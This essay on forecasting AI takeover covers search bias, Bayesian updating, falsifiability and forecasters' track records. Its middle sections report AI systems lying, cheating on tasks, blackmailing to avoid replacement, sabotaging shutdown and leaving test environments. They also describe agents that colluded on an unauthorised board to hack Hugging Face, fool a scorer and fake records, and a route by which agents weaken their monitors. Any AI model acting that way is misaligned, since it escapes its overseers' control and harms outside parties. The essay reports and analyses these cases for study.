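A reader who judges each argument fairly can still be misled about which side has the better case if people have searched much harder for arguments on one side. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made this point about AI in a 2023 essay. A small, intelligent community has spent years looking for reasons to expect disaster from AI, and no group of similar size and talent has spent as long looking for reasons to doubt it.

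Suppose there are 20 equally good arguments on each side, but believers have found 15 of theirs and sceptics only 3. Someone who reads all 18 will probably become a believer, although the full set favours neither side. She should ask how many good arguments she would expect to see if the forecast were false and people had searched just as hard for reasons to believe it.

Sempere's point fits parts of the takeover camp well. MIRI and similar organisations employ people to think about these dangers, and anyone who finds the basic argument unconvincing has little reason to apply. Someone who spots a flaw may lose interest without ever publishing the flaw. But the search has not been entirely one-sided. Carlsmith published reviews by people who thought his estimate was far too high, and philosophers such as Gallow and Thorstad have examined the power-seeking theorems in detail.

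Sceptics have different biases. Nvidia and the AI companies have far more money than the organisations that warn of takeover, and they profit when customers and governments feel safe. Many scientists who find the idea ridiculous spend an afternoon on the argument, find one weak step and stop. One of their few objections may be decisive, but they have rarely looked for other routes to the same outcome. Ord and colleagues noted that in any risk assessment, advocates of a technology may be biased towards finding it safe and protesters towards finding it dangerous.

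They recommend dividing the work between a team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a team that tries to show there is a danger, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. For a forecast of near-certain takeover, the second team would instead have to try to show how humanity might keep control. It would need time and pay comparable to the first team's, and its funders would have to reward it for finding good objections, whichever forecast they weaken.

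## Testing the forecast against evidence

Forecasters can get a starting probability from arguments about the premises, and should then raise or lower it based on how real AI systems behave. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. People who cite a misbehaving model as proof of doom, or a helpful chatbot as proof of safety, often don't make this comparison.

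### Updating by likelihood ratio

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because the hypothesis is true in one case for every four in which it is false. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that present training methods often leave AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. A company is about to test whether a new model cheats on a hard task. She thinks the model has a 60% chance of cheating if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If it cheats, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.30, or 2, and her new odds are:

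1/4 × 2 = 1/2

If the model cheats, her odds become 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, and her probability falls to 12.5%. Before the test, she thought there was a 36% chance that the model would cheat. The average of 33% and 12.5%, weighted by the chance of each result, is the 20% she started with. So nobody can consistently expect every possible result to support their view.

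Now suppose the model politely explains how to cook rice. She expected this with 99% probability whether or not the hypothesis was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 20%. A million more answers about rice would not change it either, because each would be just as likely if the hypothesis were false.

Reaching near certainty takes a lot of evidence. Going from 10% to 95% raises the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, a 171-fold increase. That would take at least eight independent observations, if each were twice as likely when the forecast is true as when it is false. Ten newspaper reports of one incident count as a single observation because they are not independent.

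Evidence from present systems also usually bears on one premise at a time. Carlsmith assigned a 40% probability to his third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise this to 67%, but with his other figures unchanged, his overall estimate would rise only from 5.1% to 8.6%. Certainty about the premise would raise the overall estimate only to 13%. Some evidence supports several premises at once and should raise the overall estimate more.

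### Whether the case for doom predicts anything

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published in November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims nobody can test. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about today's weaker systems, not for Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They think the theory most naturally implies that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, since millions of people use these systems every day in situations that never came up in training. They say people rarely, if ever, catch systems doing this.

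Some critics of these forecasts compare the pessimists to someone who suspects that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned. A person could share food for many reasons, including to poison the office, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and we have no such experience with superintelligent machines.

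Their more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not anticipate language models, or how easily developers would get friendly behaviour from them, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both. Lakatos would have called this the mark of a degenerating research programme.

One reply is that the difficulty of testing a claim early is not evidence that it is false. If an engineer says that a dam will break in any flood higher than those it has already survived, years of ordinary rain won't test her claim. Similarly, the pessimists' claim is about what happens once an AI system is strong enough to take over, which nobody can safely observe in advance. Still, without early tests, people have one less way to become confident that the claim is true.

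Another reply is that whether a theory is falsifiable depends on which rival it is compared with. Of three people watching a small kitchen fire, the first might expect it to go out, the second might expect it to spread and destroy the house, and the third might expect it to spread but do little harm. If the fire grows, that is evidence for the second view over the first, but not over the third. Similarly, people who expected powerful, general AI agents within their lifetimes made a risky prediction compared with those who thought such machines impossible. But Barnett and colleagues also expect powerful AI, so its arrival doesn't count against them. If two theories predict the same observations for the next five years, neither side can cite the lack of a test against the other.

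The passage of time provides a weak test. If one theory implies a 5% chance of takeover each year and a rival implies that takeover never happens, a year without a takeover is 0.95 times as likely under the first theory as under the second. After ten such years, a reader who began with 50% confidence in each theory should have about 37% confidence in the first. If a theory expects takeover only after some future breakthrough, the years before that breakthrough are not evidence against it.

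Defenders of these forecasts also use chess as an example of an outcome that is easier to predict than the path to it. An amateur can be sure that a top program will beat her without being able to predict its moves. But she knows that the two players are opponents, that the program is trying to win, and what winning means. With AI, people dispute all of this, including whether humans and machines would form two opposing sides.

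Someone who claims to understand AI well enough to be 99% sure that it will take over or displace humanity should be able to predict at least a few intermediate events that a rival forecaster would not expect. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it should appear in the sky next month. She may not know its colour, but if she could not predict its position, people would have little reason to act on her warning. Climate scientists who make projections for 2100 likewise have projections for 2040.

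This objection has much less force against a forecaster who gives takeover a 10% chance because nobody understands how advanced AI will behave. She neither has nor claims a detailed theory from which to derive intermediate events. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know more, so it is fair to ask them to predict such events. It is equally fair to ask this of a sceptic who is certain of safety.

### Six cases from existing models

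Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing systems in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They accept that AI systems are helpful, or at least harmless, to most users most of the time. But as with the AI that paints barns, good behaviour in ordinary conditions doesn't reveal a system's goals, so they look at unusual conditions and list six cases:

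- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write malware that could spread itself.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models chose to kill a person, or at least acted out doing so, rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in less obvious places.
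- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Nazi ideas and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, in some cases before a suicide or a suicide attempt.

All six cases bear on the premise that developers can't reliably train the goals they want. The delusions case is especially relevant because the same models can explain, when asked, why such behaviour is harmful. A model may therefore know what its developers want and still not do it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the explanation may be more mundane, such as a model losing access to that knowledge deep into a long conversation.

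Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is human behaviour. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and hold racist beliefs, so the cases, they argue, fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare. On this view, training on human writing has given AI human vices rather than incomprehensible aims.

S.K., who commented on their essay, points to AI behaviour that is harder to find in people. One ChatGPT model developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online. During its Nazi phase, Grok called itself Hitler, apparently after being instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Few people would respond to that instruction in the same way. S.K. also doubts that human drives in an AI would be reassuring, since ordinary Germans came to support the Nazis. A system with human vices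 and far more power than any human could be very dangerous, though the danger might be easier to recognise.

In 2008, long before anyone could test the idea on a chatbot, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case for instrumental convergence, including a prediction that AI systems would tend to protect themselves. Barnett and colleagues argue that training adjusts every part of a neural network directly, whereas evolution could shape behaviour only through genes. They liken training to a person's upbringing and think that someone raised to believe that lending at interest is wrong will usually believe it. Their theory therefore predicts that models will mostly want what their training rewarded. S.K. replies that societies which taught people to condemn extramarital sex did not prevent it.

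Neither side wrote down a probability for any of the six cases in advance, so a reader has to supply her own. Yudkowsky and Soares compare "alien drives" with the theory that it is "easy to make AIs nice", but a third possibility is that it is difficult but feasible. Suppose a reader starts with a third of her belief in each, and thinks six cases like these had a 5% chance of appearing if alignment is easy, 90% if it is difficult but feasible, and 95% if present methods cannot achieve it. She should then update to about 3%, 47% and 50%. The six cases nearly rule out the idea that alignment is easy, but they barely help her choose between the other two possibilities, and near certainty of extinction depends on present methods being unable to achieve alignment.

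Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that chatbots are noisy evidence, because developers train them to seem friendly, and that lessons from present models may not carry over to superintelligence. It is reasonable for them to give bad behaviour more weight than good, since the bad behaviour appears despite that training. But if lessons from present models may not carry over, the six cases are also somewhat weaker evidence.

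### The blackmail experiment

The most famous of these results comes from an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model control of a fictional company's email. In some runs, the model used evidence of an affair as blackmail to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk feel real. Willison also records that, in 2025, Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

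A model's use of blackmail to avoid replacement is relevant to the premise that a misaligned system would seek power, and Omohundro's theory predicted something like it. But researchers who want a striking result may try many scenarios, which weakens the evidence. If a fairly safe model had a 5% chance of misbehaving in each of 50 independent scenarios, it would have a 92% chance of producing at least one alarming result. Finding one such result among the 50 would then have a likelihood ratio of hardly more than 1 in favour of the model being dangerous. Measuring how often the behaviour appears across scenarios chosen in advance would give much stronger evidence.

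The cause of the behaviour also matters. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now thinks the blackmail came mainly from training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the model was imitating a familiar character rather than reasoning that survival would serve its goals. Such imitation can still do harm, but developers might be able to remove it with different training text, as Anthropic has described trying to do. A tendency that arises from pursuing almost any goal would be harder to remove.

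Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that a model had sabotaged its own shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind examined a version of the test and found that the model had resisted because it was unclear which instruction took priority. When they clarified this, the resistance disappeared. This is a reason to wait for a second team to examine such a result before applying a large likelihood ratio, though other results may have different causes.

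### Unauthorised action in 2026

By 2026 the evidence was no longer limited to scenarios about fictional companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a May report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving test environments, inventing results or trying to hide what they had done.

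These incidents support the premise about training more strongly than the blackmail experiment does, because they involve several companies and nobody staged them to impress politicians. But we can't judge how common such incidents are without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted. Forty-four would be an alarming share of a thousand tasks but a tiny share of ten million. Even knowing the rate would not settle the question, since one failure by a very powerful system could outweigh millions of successes.

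The most serious incident so far took place in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve honestly. During the tests, agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine what the agents had done and why. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what they found:

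- About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents found a general way to cheat within hours. They then spent days trying to stop the automatic scorer from noticing.
- Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it.
- Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.
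- More than 7% of the records that the investigators examined contained false entries that agents had created on purpose. All the ones they noticed were small, obvious trials.
- Agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

This is strong evidence for the premise that developers can't reliably train the goals they want. OpenAI had not asked for any of it, and too many agents took part for a one-off error to explain it. But sceptics had expected part of it. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend, among the most plausible future risks. The cheating alone therefore does little to favour the pessimists' view over the sceptics'. The scale, the cooperation between agents and the attack on an outside company are more informative, because someone who thought of reward hacking as a minor,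 correctable problem would have found them much more surprising.

The incident gives moderate support to the premise that misaligned systems seek power. Agents trying to pass a test sought access and information to help them do so, much as instrumental convergence predicts. However, investigators did not report that the agents had any general aim of controlling people, and an AI that breaks into a computer only to pass a test might stop once it has passed.

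In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom discusses a more sceptical reading from Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University. Buckley denied that the AI "wanted to hack something" and blamed people for designing a test that deliberately relaxed some security controls and measured success by whether the AI reached an objective. He is probably right about much of the cause. But companies will keep giving AI systems objectives, and his explanation predicts more trouble wherever a system can reach its objective by breaking a rule. His explanation is therefore a better reply to the claim that the agents were malicious than to the claim that their training was inadequate.

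The attack is only weak evidence that AI could defeat humanity. OpenAI later disclosed that the models had also reached credentials for four accounts on four other services. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University remarks that in several of these cases "the front door was left open". Exploiting poor security is little evidence that an AI could overcome determined resistance, and breaking into companies falls far short of taking control of states. The likelihood ratio for the premise that a misaligned AI would win is therefore only a little above 1, and it is above 1 mainly because the agents organised themselves so quickly.

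Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took a much darker view. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The figure is a judgement about how far AI has come, not a probability. In the route to takeover she later described, agents secretly keep running inside an AI company, weaken the systems that monitor them and gradually gain control of the models that come next. Her fear that there may not be another warning bears on the premise that humanity gets only one try. The July incident counts slightly against that premise, since people discovered it and OpenAI responded by slowing some research and strengthening its security. But we can't tell from it whether people would discover a more capable group of agents that was deliberately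 hiding.

The investigation also had limits. It covered only 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's account. Because there was too much data to read by hand, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for roughly 5% of the activity they were investigating. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Greenblatt expects this problem to get worse as models improve.

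### Obedience and repair

These incidents have to be weighed against the enormous amount of ordinary work in which AI systems did what people asked. Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any single solution to alignment. The company released its models, watched for problems and corrected them in later versions. In 2025, for example, OpenAI took only days to withdraw the update that had made ChatGPT so flattering. The early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed readily, but Anthropic said that the final version behaved roughly like other models in use.

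These repairs are good evidence that present methods can influence what AI systems do, but weaker evidence that they can do so reliably. In the final Opus 4, the most extreme behaviour was rare and difficult to provoke, but still more common than in earlier models. As the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out, no company has stopped determined users from talking models into breaking their rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that a superintelligence need not operate in an environment where people search for the inputs most likely to disrupt its behaviour. Perhaps not, but a widely used system will encounter many strange situations even if nobody is searching for them.

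If a system does n independent tasks without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. So 3,000 tasks without a failure suggest a rate below one per thousand, and 3 million suggest a rate below one per million. The rule applies only to conditions like those of the tests, so a record of correctly processed invoices, however long, doesn't show what the system would do if it had a real chance to seize power.

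S.K. makes a related point about the absence of plots to kill everyone. No present AI can survive without human help or take over, so an attempt would gain it nothing. If a dangerous system would bide its time, both theories predict that present models will make no such attempt, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the July agents broke rules for a small reward instead of biding their time, and they left thousands of messages about it. Pessimists have to explain this carelessness if they think present systems are already patient enough to hide their aims, but not if they expect such patience only from later systems.

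The ability to repair AI systems also bears on the premise that humanity gets only one try. Barnett and colleagues, like Kraus, doubt that there is a sharp divide between an AI too weak to win and one that nobody can stop. They see a long middle range and place Microsoft in it, because no one could easily shut the company down, but it could not easily wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about captive dragons, which will burn their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Gradual progress in AI helps only if less powerful systems reveal what more powerful ones will do, and so far people have repaired only the less powerful kind.

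### Predictions on which the camps differ

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about extinction and similar risks. It found that opposing speakers rarely disagreed about present facts and mostly disagreed about causes and about what will happen. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology but not about how fast abilities will grow or whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the method captures only what they said aloud or clearly implied. Still, if the two sides agree on present facts, another report of a chatbot lying is unlikely to resolve much of their disagreement.

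More useful tests measure how behaviour changes as systems become more capable. The suggested predictions below are worded so that each camp could assign them a probability before the end of 2028. "Pessimists" are people whose views are close to those of Yudkowsky and Soares, and "sceptics" are people whose views are close to those of Barnett and colleagues or LeCun.

| What to measure | Pessimists would expect | Sceptics would expect | Premise |
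|---|---|---|---|
| Serious unauthorised actions per million comparable tasks, in successive models | The rate stays level or rises, or old faults return in less obvious forms | The rate falls as developers correct each fault | Developers can't reliably train the goals they want |
| Self-preserving behaviour in models trained without stories of evil AI | It returns once models pursue long-term goals | It nearly disappears | Misaligned systems seek power |
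| Whether agents keep unauthorised access or computing power after their task ends | They do so repeatedly, on unrelated tasks | They stop when the task is finished | Misaligned systems seek power |
| Attacks by AI agents on organisations defended by other AI systems | Attackers gain ground, or the defending systems join them | Defenders stop a growing share | A misaligned system would win |
| Time between the start of a serious incident and its discovery | It grows as agents learn to hide | It shrinks as monitoring improves | Humanity gets only one try |

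Suppose pessimists think there is a 70% chance that agents will repeatedly keep unauthorised access after finishing unrelated tasks, and sceptics think the chance is 20%. Either result would be stronger evidence about the premise about power-seeking than thousands of polite conversations with AI systems. If agents do this, the likelihood ratio is 3.5, and a reader who was at 50% on the premise should move to 78%. If they don't, the ratio is 0.30/0.80, and she should fall to 27%.

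Some of these measurements could mislead. The rate of incidents might fall because models behave better or because they hide misbehavior better, so researchers would also need to test models with tempting opportunities to misbehave that appear real, and to develop ways of reading a model's aims from its internal workings. Companies could also lower the apparent rate by reporting fewer incidents. To prevent this, outsiders would have to choose the tasks and definitions beforehand and have access to the records.

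A pessimist might answer that his theory allows all of these results, because a superintelligence could come from a new method or behave perfectly until it could win. That may be true, but then none of these results can raise his confidence either, and his 99% must rest entirely on his original argument. A sceptic who would dismiss any incident short of an actual takeover as bad test design is also relying entirely on his original argument.

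## Forecasters' track records and expert estimates

Hardly anyone has published probabilities for tests like these in advance, but researchers have scored many thousands of other forecasts, including some about AI. A forecaster's past results can show whether the events she calls 99% likely usually happen, although nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers.

### What a wrong 99% costs

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 99% gets one of two scores:

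It happens: (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001

It doesn't happen: (0.99 − 0)² = 0.9801

Under the Brier score, one wrong forecast made at 99% adds as large a penalty as 9,801 correct ones. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 each time, so one who always says 99% does worse if she is wrong more than about a quarter of the time.

The logarithmic score is harsher. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for a failed forecast is 2.3 if she said 90%, 4.6 if she said 99%, and infinite if she said 100%, in which case no later success could make up for it.

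### Tetlock's political experts

The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock began the best-known study of expert predictions in the 1980s. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he was serving on a committee that discussed Soviet intentions when he noticed that famous experts confidently contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. He then spent 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their fields.

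*Expert Political Judgment* describes how Tetlock collected experts' forecasts. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing strength or staying about the same after the next election. The experts rated how likely each outcome was on a scale from 0 to 10, and Tetlock treated the ratings as probabilities. This produced 82,361 probabilities for roughly 28,000 questions.

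Tetlock measured both calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, and discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. A forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

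The experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates but barely better than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, reports that about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance did happen, and about 27% of those they called sure things did not. An expert who says 100% and is wrong 27% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.27, worse than answering 50% every time. Saying 73% instead would have lowered the average to 0.20.

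Tetlock's study shows that experienced people often use words like "impossible" and "certain" when they shouldn't, but these error rates don't apply directly to AI. Tetlock chose three outcomes that each had some chance of happening, so "impossible" events happened much more often than they would on a list of ways the world could end. The study therefore gives no reason to replace Huang's 0% with 15%.

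The experts' accuracy depended little on their qualifications or political views and more on how they thought. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called those who apply one big idea to every subject hedgehogs, and those who combine many smaller ideas foxes. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing, while foxes did somewhat better than guessing. Hedgehogs also learned less from surprises. Collins reports that foxes changed their estimates by about 59% as much as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. If a result should have moved them from 50% to 80%, a typical fox would have gone to about 68% and a typical hedgehog to about 56%.

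Someone who derives near-certain extinction from a single theory of intelligence and someone who derives zero risk from the theory that language models are a dead end are both reasoning like hedgehogs. Tetlock's results are a reason to trust both of them less, but they don't refute either, because they are averages over many people and political questions.

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence agency paid for a series of forecasting tournaments, for which Tetlock and his colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers. Some volunteers did well year after year, and the team called the best 2% superforecasters. Most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the superforecasters proved their skill at predicting much less far ahead than forecasts of AI takeover usually look.

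### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied predictions about AI itself in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI as capable as a human. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI researchers. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. The data didn't support this, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that they always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is close enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass anyone. About a third of the predictions did fall 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 earlier predictions that had already failed showed a similar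 pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

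Armstrong then compared four groups in a cleaned version of the data. The share of predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% among researchers who specialised in human-level AI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Those who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it soonest, but the samples were very small.

Other parts of the 2012 paper are still useful. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a unique task that provides no feedback for decades. Published predictions are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone who doesn't expect human-level AI for 50 years has little reason to write about it. A survey in the early 1970s suggested that most computer scientists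 did not expect it before 2014, a much more cautious view than the famous predictions of the time.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply this research to extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped found, recruited 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. They made forecasts, explained them, discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

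The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined, and the blog Astral Codex Ten discusses the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
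|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Very few participants came close to the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. The definition of extinction explains a small part of this gap, since an AI takeover that left a million people alive would not count.

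Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, accurate short-range forecasts and accurate guesses about what other participants would say. Rewarding those guesses gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can check, but participants could also win by correctly guessing that others would make a particular mistake. The participants who guessed others' answers most accurately gave lower estimates of every kind of extinction.

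In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most, thought that participants had spread their efforts too thinly over 59 questions. He also met no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of them.

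The mix of participants may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many people in that movement worry that AI could cause human extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The percentage format may have drawn attention to numbers between 1 and 99. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody tested this in the tournament.

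Humanity's survival to 2100 would hardly settle the dispute between the two groups, because both expect it. The experts put the chance at 97% and the superforecasters at 99.6%. If humanity does survive, a reader who started with equal confidence in each group should end with about 49% confidence in the experts.

### The first 38 results

Participants also answered questions with much earlier deadlines, and 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Four of the 38 concerned AI performance. Three were on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school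 pupils. An AI reached that level in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. The same progress in language models led to all four outcomes, so they are not independent tests.

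On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon removal was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general expectation of rapid technological change, and not only knowledge of AI.

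Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

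Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction. Forecasters in the most accurate quarter did not consistently give higher or lower risks than those in the least accurate quarter. So a reader can't use accuracy through 2025 to decide whose forecasts about 2100 to trust. A correlation might still appear after 2030, when the next set of questions will have answers.

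After the tournament, the organisers partly tested whether the superforecasters would have worried more about extinction if they had foreseen how fast AI would improve. They asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans across most tasks, would exist by 2070. The median estimate of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, a large relative increase but still a third of the experts' 3%. Most of the superforecasters evidently doubted the later premises, that such an AI would try to kill everyone and would succeed.

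### Yudkowsky, Hinton and the sceptics

Some readers prefer to judge forecasters individually. In 1999, at about age 20, Yudkowsky expected that machines built atom by atom would arrive by 2010 and would probably lead to human extinction. Two years later, he thought his own small institute could build a superhuman AI, probably by around 2010. Ben Garfinkel, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, collected these predictions in 2022 and argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky less. Yudkowsky replied that he had rejected these views long ago and that it was unfair to judge him by them.

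His age is a good reason to give the nanotechnology forecast little weight. It is still somewhat relevant because, like his AI forecast, it predicted that a new technology would arrive suddenly and kill everyone by default. He once found an argument of this kind convincing when its conclusion was false, at least for the date he gave.

Yudkowsky has done better on the speed of AI progress. In early 2022, Christiano published an 8% probability that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky published one of at least 16%. Both expected it not to happen, but it did. Yudkowsky had given it twice Christiano's probability and about seven times that of the tournament's superforecasters. One result with a likelihood ratio of 2 is modest evidence for his view of how fast AI improves, and almost no evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

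Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or perhaps ten. AI now helps with many scans, but American hospitals employed more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton was partly right about the technology, but he overlooked the rest of a radiologist's job and the time hospitals need to change. Forecasters of takeover could make a similar mistake if they infer what an AI will control only from what it can do.

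Sceptics have often erred in the other direction. LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about situations like this. LeCun can reply that a correct answer in words doesn't show that a machine understands the physical world, but his example was about what a system could learn from text.

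In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all of his previous public bets, bet that no AI would earn A grades on most of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them within three months. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared, Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He was right that larger models would keep inventing facts, but if the title meant that abilities would stop improving, it was wrong.

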